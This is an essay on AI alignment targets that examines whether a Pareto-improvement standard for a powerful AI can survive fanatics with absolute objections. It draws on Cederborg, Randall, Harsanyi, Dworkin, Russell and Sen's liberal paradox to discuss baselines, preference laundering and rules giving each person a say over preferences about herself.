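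Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes that nothing a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, would ever be a Pareto improvement for a large group of people, and therefore calls the proposal incoherent. Both claims go beyond what the argument shows. Two people of a certain kind would be enough to block every outcome, but nobody has shown that two such people exist. And a test can be well defined even if nothing passes it. If nothing did pass, the negotiation that is supposed to follow wouldn't make sense, because the parties would have nothing to negotiate about.

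### Why a larger set of options doesn't help

Cederborg suggested thinking of the Pareto test as many trillions of separate requirements, because a large share of humanity has firm views about the fate of billions of others. Randall agreed, but he expected many plans to meet all the requirements because the AI would have septillions of stars within reach.

A rough calculation supports Randall if the requirements are independent of each other. Suppose the AI can put each of 10²⁴ stars to one of two uses, which gives 2 to the power of 10²⁴ possible arrangements. If there are ten trillion (10¹³) requirements, and each rules out half of the arrangements that the others allow, then 2 to the power of (10²⁴ − 10¹³) arrangements remain, which is still an enormous number.

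But Gregg's and Jeff's requirements are closely related. Gregg rules out every outcome that helps one group of people, and Jeff rules out every outcome that helps anyone else, so no plan that helps somebody can satisfy both men, however many plans we search. Randall had allowed for this by limiting his claim to requirements that aren't "pathological", and he counted Gregg's and Jeff's as pathological.

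### Bob, who objects to the AI itself

Cederborg's second argument needs only one fanatic, Bob, who can be less extreme. Bob already lives in a world where heretics go unpunished, but he can't accept an AI that has the power to punish them, chooses not to, and then decides the future of humanity.

1. Bob considers a powerful AI unethical if it lets heretics escape punishment.
2. He thinks a world whose fate depends on an unethical AI is worse than a world without AI, however much anyone offers him.
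3. The baseline is a world with no superintelligence.
4. Cara is a heretic, and she strongly objects to being punished.
5. If the AI punishes Cara, she is worse off than in the baseline. If it doesn't, Bob is. So no powerful AI passes.

Cederborg had described people like this before, in the discussion under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He wrote that they regard any world in which an unethical AI has held such power as "a dark world", which he later called a Dark Future.

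He also used the name Bob for other people. The Bob who bargained with Dave in the last section got heretics punished because the heretics had no veto. Another Bob wants only one outcome and considers all others equally terrible. He would take control of an AI that adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling them to have the same variance, because rescaling would give his favourite an enormous score. The Bob in this section can block outcomes but can't take control.

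Cederborg argued that this Bob's morality is made up of common attitudes. Most people think a trained firefighter has special duties when people are trapped in a burning building. Many would condemn a man who saw a serious crime and didn't call the police, though he safely could have. Many also think badly of people who get along with the wicked, and care, for its own sake, about who holds power. Bob is unusual because he combines these attitudes into a view that he lets nothing outweigh.

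Unusual combinations of attitudes turn up in a large population. If one person in a hundred held each of four such attitudes, and the attitudes were independent, one person in a hundred million would hold all four, or about 80 people alive today. The table shows how rare objectors must be for a population of eight billion to be likely to contain none.

| How common the objector is | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
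|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 8% | 0.3% |

Bob's argument needs at least one objector. Gregg and Jeff's needs at least two, whose lists of heretics together cover everyone. Saying that such people are very rare is a weak reply, because they would have to be so rare that we wouldn't expect even one on Earth, and no survey could establish that.

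The argument also applies to people who have nothing against anyone. Suppose Ann believes that human beings should govern themselves and that no benefit could justify handing the future to a machine. If the baseline is a world without superintelligence, she blocks every plan that puts an AI in charge, whether or not it punishes Cara. Cederborg made the related point that strong opinions about who should be in charge are common and often incompatible. Ann's view is much more common than Bob's. It is also easier to accommodate, because she might accept an AI that carried out limited tasks and left people in control.

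### Does Bob really object to the AI for its own sake?

In the comments under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Randall asked why Bob wouldn't tolerate an AI that makes heretics better off if he tolerates trade that does the same. This might be a good question to ask Gregg, but Bob thinks that someone as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics, and a baker who sells them bread has no such power.

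Randall considered letting the AI make its twenty cakes and then dismantle itself, which would leave no unethical AI behind. But he recognized that Bob presumably cares about the whole course of history, not just how it ends.

A better objection was that Bob wouldn't mind the AI if there were no heretics. Randall concluded that Bob must object to the AI only because he wants something else, such as for heretics to be punished. Cederborg replied that both worlds Bob is comparing contain unpunished heretics, but only one contains an unethical AI, and Bob prefers the world without it for that reason alone.

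Cederborg has the stronger argument. A duty can depend on circumstances without being a means to anything. Someone who condemns a lifeguard for ignoring a drowning swimmer has no complaint about him when nobody is drowning, but that doesn't mean she condemns him in order to achieve something.

Randall also suspected that Bob would accept an idle AI in exchange for enough torture of heretics, in which case Bob's objection isn't infinitely strong. That may be true, but it doesn't help, because Bob would accept nothing else in exchange and Cara refuses to agree to the torture.

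Randall then summarised Bob's morality as five principles, the last being that no amount of goodness can compensate for a single forbidden act. Cederborg rejected the summary, arguing that Bob may believe people can make up for most wrongs with sincere regret, or even with enough money. But Bob applies the label "unethical" directly to an AI that fails to punish, and nothing the AI does later can remove it, just as a murderer remains a murderer. Cederborg expected this attitude to be very stable under reflection because it involves no calculation that could be mistaken.

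Cederborg is probably right that Bob would still call the AI unethical after reflection. But to block the AI, Bob must also rank every world run by an unethical AI below the world without one, however many lives the AI would save. Reflection might change that ranking even if Bob still called the AI unethical, just as someone can call a surgeon a murderer and still want him to operate if their child will otherwise die. Cederborg conceded that people who care more about stopping the wrong side from winning than about stopping the world from burning "might not be very common".

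### Randall's estimates and Cederborg's answers

Randall estimated a 20% chance that objections like Bob's rule out every Pareto improvement. He gave three reasons for thinking this unlikely, each with its own rough probability, and warned that his numbers weren't very stable or precise.

| Possible way out | Randall's credence | Cederborg's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's beliefs don't survive extrapolation | 20% | Extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob |
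| Some improvement is compatible with Bob's beliefs, such as an AI that can't punish Cara and so has no duty to | 50% | Creating an AI that can't punish is morally equivalent to not punishing |
| A parliament of extrapolated minds finds an ingenious solution | 80% | Cleverness would only confirm that nothing passes |

If these were independent, the probability that all three fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%. The third lowers this probability the most, and without it the figure would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Randall's overall figure of 20% is higher than 8%, which makes sense if he thought they would tend to fail together.

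The third is also the least convincing. Under the proposal, an AI first works out which plans are Pareto improvements, and the delegates then negotiate over those plans. No part of this process is meant to lengthen the list. If delegates could add plans by finding ways around the rules, the fanatics' delegates could add plans for punishing heretics. People would then lose the protection the Pareto test was meant to provide.

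For the second way out, Randall also suggested creating many AIs of roughly human ability that would each improve the world without determining its fate. Cederborg answered that, for Bob, creating them would itself determine the world's fate. Cederborg can decide what Bob thinks because he invented him, but real people would disagree about whether such a solution satisfies them, and a Pareto test requires all of them to accept it. The suggestion would probably work for Ann if she only wants humans to stay in charge.

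### Would such values survive extrapolation?

The standard could use people's extrapolated preferences instead of their present ones. According to Arbital, extrapolation in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes giving people perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. CEV then acts on what most extrapolated people would agree on, so one person's objection wouldn't necessarily stop it, whereas a Pareto test applied to the same preferences would give that person a veto.

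Extrapolation should help when hostility depends on a factual mistake. If Bob wants heretics punished because he thinks God commands it, he may lose interest once he learns that there is no God or that God commands no such thing. Randall noted that heresy might not mean anything once everyone knew what the universe is really like. He also thought that most of his moral disagreements come from differences in experience, knowledge and reflection. Extrapolation would remove those differences, leaving only differences in genes and in the order in which people learned things.

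This is plausible for most people, but among billions, even a few exceptions could be a problem. Suppose extrapolation removes Bob's values from 999 out of every 1,000 people who hold them. If 80 people hold them at the start, there is about an 8% chance that at least one still will afterward. If one person in a million holds them, that is 8,000 people, and about eight still will.

That calculation treats each person's change of mind as independent. The best case for extrapolation is that a decisive argument against Bob's values, available to everyone who thinks carefully enough, might persuade all the Bobs at once. Randall mentioned moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Cederborg doubted that this would help. Bob could learn that his values conflict with the objectively correct morality and still hold them, unless he also strongly wanted to follow that morality.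 For moral realism to be enough, the truths would also have to motivate everyone who understood them, and philosophers have never agreed on whether moral truths could do that.

Cederborg thought it would be a very bad idea for designers to adjust the method of extrapolation until Bob becomes harmless. The same method would apply to everybody, so adjusting it to change Bob could change other people in ways nobody foresaw. A Bob who is deeply attached to his morality would also find the result horrifying. Randall accepted that risk as one that every form of CEV carries. But if designers choose the method because it produces agreement, the agreement is very weak evidence of what people would want after reflection.

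### The baseline of an AI that does nothing

Randall later realised he had missed that Davidad's baseline was a world with no superintelligence, so Bob's objection applies as soon as the AI exists. Bob regards the result as a Dark Future whether the AI makes a single cake or does nothing. The baseline isn't a Dark Future, so no option can be at least as good for him as the baseline. Randall called this argument "100% correct", which seems to replace his earlier 20% for this baseline.

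He then proposed a different baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing. If creating the AI was a moral mistake, it is too late to undo that mistake by the time the AI compares plans. Bob can no longer object to a plan just because the AI exists in it, since the AI exists in the baseline too. Bob would also have to consider what would happen if the AI stayed idle, since its makers or another group would probably try something else.

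Cederborg answered with another character, Bob2, who agrees with Bob about morality but doesn't consider something that never acts to be a person. So Bob2 thinks nobody unethical is in charge as long as the AI stays idle.

| | No superintelligence | AI exists but never acts | AI acts and doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a Dark Future for Bob? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a Dark Future for Bob2? | No | No | Yes |

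The new baseline removes Bob's veto because he now compares one Dark Future with another, so he has no reason to refuse cake. But it gives Bob2 a veto because, in his view, any action by the AI turns an acceptable world into a Dark Future. Cederborg saw no reason why learning more facts would bring the two men to agree, since they differ in what they value. He expected many people in a population of billions to share Bob2's view.

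Randall found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob. He thought the new baseline was an improvement and that this was no longer the biggest problem. His point about what happens if the AI stays idle gives some support to this. If another group would soon launch a superintelligence that also doesn't punish heretics, Bob2 faces a Dark Future in the baseline too and loses his reason to object. But this depends on what the other group would build. If it launched a misaligned AI by mistake, someone might see the result as a disaster rather than as rule by an unethical person.

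The do-nothing baseline also has a limitation unrelated to fanatics. An existing AI can use it to decide what to do next, but a government can't use it to decide whether to allow the AI to be built, because at that point the alternative is still a world without the AI. If developers could build first and apply the do-nothing baseline afterwards, they could bypass the objections of everyone who didn't want the AI built. Davidad's standard was supposed to apply to plans before anyone carried them out.

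### A baseline so bad that almost anything is better

Cederborg also tried a baseline that he was sure nobody would choose, in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. Almost any change would be a relief, but Gregg and Jeff still block every plan because easing anyone's pain would help a heretic. Both men stay in pain too, because each considers the other a heretic and blocks any plan that would help him.

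So lowering the baseline doesn't help against people who object to any improvement, however badly off everyone is. But Cederborg admitted such people would have to be much more extreme than Bob or Bob2. He imagined they might share an undiscovered psychological condition and have followed the rules of a strict religious upbringing extremely rigidly.

Bob would probably accept some plans that Gregg and Jeff reject. For example, if an AI stopped the burning for everyone except heretics, Bob wouldn't consider the plan unethical, because heretics would still be punished. Cara would be no worse off than in the baseline, where she was also burning. If Bob were the only fanatic, this plan would therefore pass, even though Cara would keep burning. A lower baseline may let more plans pass, but some of them will be appalling.

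### Unanimity rules in politics

Economists have long known that requiring unanimous consent has serious drawbacks. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve it only if almost everyone agreed. His reasoning was close to Davidad's. If a project is worth more than it costs, there should be some way to divide the cost so that everybody gains. If no division wins general agreement, the project probably isn't worth it.

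Suppose a bridge is worth 10 to each of 100 villagers and costs 600. If each pays 6 in tax, everyone gains 4. But if approval has to be unanimous, one villager, Ben, can refuse unless he pays no tax and the others give him 300. The other 99 would still gain, because they would pay 900 for a bridge worth 990 to them. If Cara makes the same demand, the bridge isn't worth enough to the others to satisfy both, and the village may end up without a bridge that everyone wants.

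James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this problem central to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As a voting rule requires more people to agree, it becomes less likely to impose losses on those who vote no, and under unanimity it can't impose any. But the time and effort needed to reach a decision also rise, especially fast near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand more. Buchanan and Tullock argued that people choosing a constitution should look for the rule that minimizes the combined burden of imposed losses and decision-making, and that this rule will often require less than unanimity. Wicksell had also accepted slightly less than unanimity.

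An AI that could read preferences accurately would solve much of this problem, because it would know that Ben wants the bridge and is only bluffing. But Gregg isn't bluffing when he refuses to let heretics use a bridge, so he won't change his mind when the AI finds out how he feels. Wicksell's reasoning assumes that some payment would make up for each person's losses, but no payment would make up for Gregg's.

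A larger population makes it harder for any outcome to pass. If one person in 100,000 has an absolute objection, a village of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while the world has about 80,000 of them. People also can't escape a superintelligence that determines the future of the planet by moving away, as a villager who hates the bridge could.

Economists usually leave these objectors out without saying so, as Erik did in Cederborg's example. The evidence from economics that Pareto improvements exist for whole populations is therefore weaker than it seems.

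### What an AI would do if nothing passed

Randall assumed that the AI would do nothing, but doing nothing also fails against Davidad's baseline, a world in which the AI never existed. The AI can't recreate that world, and Bob considers even an idle AI a Dark Future. Taken literally, the rule then forbids every option, including inaction. The do-nothing baseline at least avoids this problem, because inaction can't leave anyone worse off than inaction would.

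Designers would therefore have to specify in advance what the AI does if no plan passes. If they tell it to choose the admissible plan with the highest product of gains, and there are no admissible plans, the instruction has no answer. The software will then do whatever its programmers set as the default, perhaps without much thought. If the default is to pick the plan with the fewest objections, the AI will be following a different and weaker standard. Randall advised that if the scheme can't work, it should "fail gracefully" and not produce an AI that tortures people.

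In Davidad's scheme, the system would stay in its container and no plan would come out. That would protect people from a bad plan but leave them exposed to every other threat. Diseases would go on killing people, and other developers could keep working on their own systems. In one of Cederborg's later examples, an AI never acts, and somebody else eventually launches a misaligned AI that kills everyone.

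The container could stay shut even if some plan would pass, because a plan can leave only with a proof that it meets the specification. If the specification says that nobody may prefer the baseline, the proof has to cover the preferences of eight billion people, some of whom understand the world in ways the designers never thought of. If each person independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of having an absolute objection to a plan, the chance that nobody has one is about 0.03%.

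## Excluding hostile preferences or giving each person a say over preferences about herself

If the AI can't cure Cara because Ben wants her to suffer, the obvious fix is to ignore what Ben wants for her. In the cake example, if the fanatic's hostility counts for zero, then two new cakes for everyone is a Pareto improvement, and he no longer gets extra cake for hating people. But somebody has to say which wishes the AI should ignore and why. Philosophers and economists worked on that question long before anyone applied it to AI. Cederborg prefers to give each person a say over other people's preferences about her instead.

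### Harsanyi on antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who judged outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he made two corrections to those preferences. The first replaces what people seem to want with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in the right state of mind to choose. These are close to extrapolated preferences. The second correction removes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive the first.

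His reason was that our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill and sympathy. If Ann cares about Ben, she has a reason to help him get what he wants, but no amount of goodwill towards Ben can oblige her to help him hurt Cara out of malice. Only the hostile part of Ben's personality is excluded from the moral community, so his wishes for food, health and friends still count as much as anyone's.

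Harsanyi noted that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. Smart had imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that others are in torment and is delighted. He thought this universe better than one where the same being is saddened by the same belief, since the pleasure is real and there are no victims. Smart may be right about that pleasure, but his example gives an AI no reason to make Cara suffer. At most, it suggests that the AI should care how Ben feels while ignoring his wish that she suffer.

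A bigger problem is that Harsanyi had no general test for which preferences to exclude. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's view that we need only respect people's legitimate interests, but conceded that Nelson had offered no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi's own list consists of motives, so an AI would have to identify the motive behind each preference. Ben, for example, thinks he is being just rather than malicious.

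### Dworkin on external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin classified preferences by what they are about, whatever the motive. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction, from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as one between personal preferences, which are about what the person who holds them does or gets, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that a utilitarian calculation should ignore external preferences because counting them is double counting, which violates people's right to equal consideration.

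In one of Dworkin's examples, a village chooses between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 villagers want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and another 20 won't use either building but support the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if everyone's preference counts, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences count. The theatregoers lose the first vote because other people think more highly of swimmers. Dworkin was especially worried that racial prejudice could deprive people of medicine or schooling in the same way.

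H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that nobody is counted twice here. The 40 swimmers and their 20 admirers have one vote each, so leaving out the admirers treats people unequally. Hart seems right that nobody is counted twice, but there is still a claim about fairness, that how much Cara gets shouldn't depend on how many people like her.

A Pareto test doesn't add up votes, so it can't double count preferences in the way Dworkin describes. But external preferences do more damage under a Pareto test, because a single admirer of athletes could veto the theatre. Dworkin's conclusion that external preferences should be excluded therefore applies better to a Pareto test than his argument about double counting does.

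His distinction is also hard to apply to personal preferences that are based on external ones, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats separately. For example, Ann may want to swim only in a pool without foreigners. Her preference is personal because it is about where she swims, but she has it only because of what she thinks of foreigners. If the AI counts it, her prejudice still influences what the AI does. If the AI discards every personal preference that depends on a view of other people, it may also have to discard Ann's wish to have dinner with her friends.

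### Goodin on laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering". In his 1980s essay *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010), he pointed out that if we judge outcomes only by how much utility they contain, we can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging the same person's sadism.

One remedy, which Goodin called an output filter, is to let every preference into the calculation and then block certain results, as a right to life does. He favoured an input filter, which keeps perverse preferences out of the calculation. He argued that people already launder their own preferences. In public debate, they tend to hold back wishes they would be ashamed to defend, so a society that ignores those wishes is partly following its members' own judgment.

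Cederborg's economist Erik could rely on this kind of self-censorship, but an AI that reads people's preferences directly would bypass it. People who are proud of their hatred also don't censor themselves. If Ben gladly tells everyone that heretics should burn, the AI needs some other reason to ignore that preference.

### Russell's use of the idea for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the idea of excluding hostile preferences to AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The first of its three principles, which he restated in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Taken literally, that includes sadists' preferences. In slides on the same ideas, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposed to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism,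 pride and envy.

The book has a simple model that explains why pride and envy are on the list. Let A be Ann's own well-being and B be Ben's. Suppose she cares about Ben at a rate c, envies him at a rate e when he is ahead, and takes pride at a rate p in being ahead of him. Her utility is then

A + cB − e(B − A) + p(A − B) = (1 + e + p)A + (c − e − p)B.

If e + p is greater than c, Ann is better off by her own standards when Ben does worse, just as she would be if she were malicious.

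"Zeroing out" can mean two things in this model. Suppose c is 0.3 and e + p is 0.5, so Ann gives Ben's well-being a weight of −0.2. The AI could replace −0.2 with zero, which would make her indifferent to Ben. Or it could remove only her envy and pride, which would leave her kindness, with its weight of 0.3. If a plan lowers Ann's well-being by 1 and raises Ben's by 4, it makes her worse off if she is indifferent to him. If she is kind, it changes her utility by −1 + 0.3 × 4 = +0.2, so it passes.

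Russell's AI weighs everyone's preferences against each other, so one sadist among billions would hardly affect the result even if his sadism counted. Under Davidad's standard, the same sadist could block a plan. Excluding hostile preferences is therefore much more important for a Pareto test than for Russell's proposal.

Russell also relies on what Goodin would call an output filter. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he discussed someone whose deeply held religious belief requires killing you, and said that your right to life would always take precedence. The belief can still count, but only up to a limit.

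Developers could apply a similar idea to current training methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, and not selecting AI agents by how well they do relative to others. An AI without spite might be easier to exploit, though the Center didn't think this drawback outweighed the benefits.

### Four hard cases

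Harsanyi's and Dworkin's tests both exclude Ben's wish that Cara suffer, if we accept that Ben is malicious. Their results overlap much less in other cases.

| What Ann wants | Harsanyi's test | Dworkin's test |
|---|---|---|
| Ben shouldn't have a bigger house than hers | Ignore it as envy | Ignore it |
| The man who attacked her should suffer for it | Unclear | Ignore it, but count her wish to be safe |
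| Ben should stop eating food that disgusts her | Count it, if she bears him no ill will | Ignore it, unless the smell reaches her |
| Cara should recover from her illness | Count it | Ignore it |

Even envy, which looks like the easiest case, is hard to exclude, because Ann can reword her wish. If she says she wants to own the biggest house in the village, her preference seems to be about what she gets, but nobody can satisfy it without limiting the size of Ben's house. She may also have a reason other than envy. If the local school gives places to the families with the biggest houses, her daughter could lose a place because of Ben's extension.

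Retribution is more difficult. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, but Ann may think her attacker deserves to be punished without feeling any ill will towards him. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from the willingness to punish people who break social norms. That distinction would let the AI count Ann's wish, but Ben also thinks he is punishing someone for breaking a norm. To count Ann's wish and ignore his, the AI has to judge that assault deserves punishment and heresy doesn't. Almost everyone reading this would agree with that moral judgment, but the own-lights standard was attractive because it didn't require designers to make any.

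Dworkin's test handles disgust better than Harsanyi's. A majority can be sincerely disgusted by what two men do in their own bedroom without wishing them harm, so Harsanyi's test, which looks for malice, may count the majority's objection. Dworkin's test excludes that objection but still allows Ann to complain about smells and noise that reach her. James Mirrlees, another contributor to Sen and Williams's book, suggested ignoring some effects on a person who "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what somebody else does. That seems reasonable for mild irritation, but people can't usually decide to stop being disgusted.

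Dworkin's test also excludes an altruist's wish, because that wish is about somebody else. Suppose one dose of medicine is worth 10 to Ben and 8 to Cara, and Cara has a friend for whom her recovery is worth 3. Counting the friend's wish gives Cara the dose by 11 to 10, and Ben loses it because he has no friends. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argued that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious, except for its effect on how the person who has that concern feels.

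Counting kind wishes has more value when they protect someone whose own interests don't count. If hens aren't part of the population, only Ben's concern protects them, and counting it doesn't count their interests twice. Ignoring kind wishes would also mean that the father's wish to give up some comfort for his children's health couldn't make that plan pass.

Whichever test the designers choose, excluding preferences weakens the connection between a Pareto improvement and consent. Ben still prefers the world where Cara is ill, and he will know that the AI disregarded his preference. A stakeholder who expects the designers to exclude his goals also has a reason to hide or disguise them, which is what Davidad wanted to avoid.

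### Randall's two repairs

Randall accepted that people like Gregg and Jeff make Pareto improvements very unlikely. He then suggested two ways to remove what he called utility-inverting preferences, which are preferences for other people to get less of what they want.

- The first removes these preferences from the delegates who negotiate for each person. Randall called the result "Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition".
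- The second leaves the delegates alone but ignores utility-inverting preferences when deciding which plans are Pareto improvements. Nobody could reject a plan because it makes Dave happier, but people could reject it because they dislike the sound of Dave cracking his knuckles.

Randall suggested that if Gregg likes to see heretics burn for aesthetic reasons, the AI could use augmented reality to show him heretics burning without hurting anyone. Cederborg answered that this wouldn't satisfy people whose preferences are about what really happens to heretics.

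His main objection was that fanatics have other reasons to demand punishment. Bob doesn't want an unethical AI to decide the future, and that preference isn't a wish for Cara to suffer. Under the first repair, Bob's delegate doesn't want Cara's suffering for its own sake but still prefers an AI that punishes her. Under the second, Bob's preference about the AI still counts in the Pareto test, so he can still block every plan that spares her.

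Cederborg also introduced George, who thinks it would be "sort of nice" if heretics were put in whatever situation he would most regret being in. His wish makes no reference to suffering or to what the heretics want, so a filter based on those things might miss it. In a negotiation where a lottery could put George in charge, even a mild preference for something terrible gives his delegate a threat to bargain with.

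In Cederborg's last example, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose, have a disagreement about some old stones that has nothing to do with hurting anyone. Builders first used the stones in a Middle Kingdom temple and later reused them in a New Kingdom one, and both temples are now gone. Intef thinks that anyone with the power to do so must rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose thinks they must rebuild the newer one. Suppose the AI ignores all hostile, dangerous and unreasonable preferences, and all preferences about human beings or the AI itself. If it never acts, somebody else will eventually launch a misaligned AI that destroys the stones and kills everyone. Both men would regard that as an accident, and so as less bad than someone deliberately leaving the right temple unbuilt.

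| What happens | For Intef | For Ahmose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a misaligned AI destroys the stones | – | – |
| The AI rebuilds the older temple | Better | Worse |
| The AI rebuilds the newer temple | Worse | Better |
| The AI rebuilds neither | Worse | Worse |

No plan passes, and the alternative is that everyone dies. As Cederborg stressed, neither man's demand is hostile or difficult to satisfy on its own. But each man would also have to prefer the death of everyone on Earth to seeing the stones in the wrong temple. Their preferences are extreme because neither man will accept anything in exchange, and an AI can't detect this by looking only at what the preferences are about.

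Dworkin's test excludes many more preferences than Randall's repairs do, including those in Cederborg's examples. Those preferences are about whether an AI is ethical, how it treats heretics and what it builds with some stones, not about what Bob, George or Intef does or gets. If the AI counted only personal preferences, plans could pass again. But it would ignore most political convictions, including Ann's belief that humanity shouldn't hand its future to a machine. She could still object to a machine ruling her, but not to its ruling everyone else.

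### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg doubted that anyone could list every kind of dangerous preference, so he proposed asking the person whom the preference concerns. He first suggested the rule as a change to PCEV, the version of coherent extrapolated volition in which delegates negotiate. If a preference is about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if

1. it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
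2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule applies to everyone, so Steve's preferences about Bob are subject to Bob's approval too. Cederborg later described the general feature such a rule provides, "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence" (SPADI). An AI design has SPADI if it gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts.

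He argues that a clever AI can find ways around almost any constraint. If it wants to hurt Steve, it could create other minds that Steve cares about and hurt them without touching him. So the AI's goals for Steve matter most to him, and he needs influence when the AI acquires them.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives an example of what the rule could prevent. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. A voting method that picks whichever option beats every other in a one-on-one vote would have to select this outcome. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI discards the majority's preference before the vote because the 49% it concerns don't approve of it.

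Cederborg also argued that no AI can both have this feature and simply do what a group wants. In his example, everyone except Dave wants the AI to change Dave so that he no longer likes cracking his knuckles. They all agree that this is their only disagreement, and nobody has views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants changes Dave, while an AI with SPADI leaves him alone. The argument seems right for this case, but real groups contain many people who care about autonomy, so the example doesn't show how often the two kinds of AI would act differently.

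A Pareto test would also leave Dave alone, since changing him makes him worse off by his own standards. The rule adds protection from other people's vetoes. Ben's objection to Cara's cure is about Cara, doesn't come from concern for her well-being, and doesn't have her approval, so the rule lets the AI cure her.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Cederborg claimed that this feature is necessary for an AI to be safe for individuals, but far from sufficient. Without it, he argued, Steve has no reason to expect an AI that gets its goals from billions of people to want to help him rather than hurt him. He thought this would hold for a new proposal even if nobody could find a specific flaw in it, because PCEV had been fairly popular for years before anyone noticed its problem.

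That history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the feature is necessary. Suppose designers build an AI to promote each person's well-being and ignore what people want for each other. Steve has no say in which preferences about him the AI adopts, but he has some reason to expect help. Davidad's standard would also protect him by rejecting any plan that leaves him below the baseline. Cederborg can reply that the designers may misunderstand Steve's well-being, or that no plan would pass. Both risks are serious, but they depend on the design.

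He acknowledged that the feature is underspecified and that many borderline cases would be arbitrary. He thought it was still useful for ruling out designs that clearly lack it, and he counted every version of CEV among them. Designers would need answers to several harder questions to build an AI that has the feature.

Cederborg's rule depends on whom a preference is about. Bob's objection seems to be about the AI, though he calls the AI unethical because it doesn't punish Cara. Unless the AI traces his objection back to her and asks for her approval, the objection still counts under Cederborg's rule, as it did under Randall's repairs. Tracing preferences this way can reach very many people, because Ann's belief that humans should govern themselves is in some sense about everyone. Intef's wish isn't about any person, so the rule doesn't exclude it, and a strict Pareto test still rejects every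 plan.

A rule that lets each person exclude preferences about herself runs into trouble when a preference concerns two people. Ben wants to live with Ann, but she doesn't want to live with him. She can refuse to let his wish count because it is about her, but her wish to keep him out of her house is also about him, so he could do the same. To protect Ann, the rule has to treat her home as hers to control, which requires a theory of rights.

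**Who decides what counts as concern for well-being?** A missionary may want the AI to convert Cara by force because he believes this will save her from hell. If his intention is enough to make this concern for her well-being, his wish counts even though she objects. If the AI uses its own theory of well-being, whoever chose that theory has a lot of power over Cara. Requiring her approval even for kind wishes would solve this, but the AI might then have to ignore parents' concern for a child who is too young to approve.

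**Does Steve approve now, or after reflection?** If the AI asks an extrapolated version of Steve, that version may approve of something the present Steve finds horrifying.

The rule handles some of the earlier cases well. It counts Ann's hope that Cara recovers, but ignores her envy of Ben's house unless he approves. But it also gives the man who attacked Ann a say over whether her wish to see him punished counts. Her wish to be safe is about herself, so the AI could still restrain him to protect her, but it would ignore her belief that he deserves to suffer. Some people will see that as an advantage of the rule, and others as an injustice to victims.

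### Sen's theorem

Giving people control over their own lives can conflict with giving everyone what they want. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using an example in which two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

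| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that society lets each man decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and also respects any preference that both men share.

1. Prude would choose for nobody to read it over reading it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
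2. Lewd would choose to read it over nobody reading it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

As Econlib explains, these rankings form a cycle. Whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher.

The theorem doesn't depend on this story. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a lecture on Sen's article, defines a person as decisive over two options if society must rank them as she does. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options. Suppose Ann is decisive over w and x, and Ben is decisive over y and z. Ann ranks the options z, w, x, y from best to worst, and Ben ranks them x, y, z, w. Society must put w above x because of Ann, and y above z because of Ben. Both of them prefer x to y and z to w, so if everyone else does too, society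 must agree. Society then ranks w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w, which is a cycle. If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough, as with Prude and Lewd. If both people are decisive over the same pair, they only have to disagree about it to produce a contradiction.

Besides minimal liberty and the Pareto principle, the proof requires society's method to work whatever preferences people have. Sen named all three conditions and defended his result in his reply to two critics.

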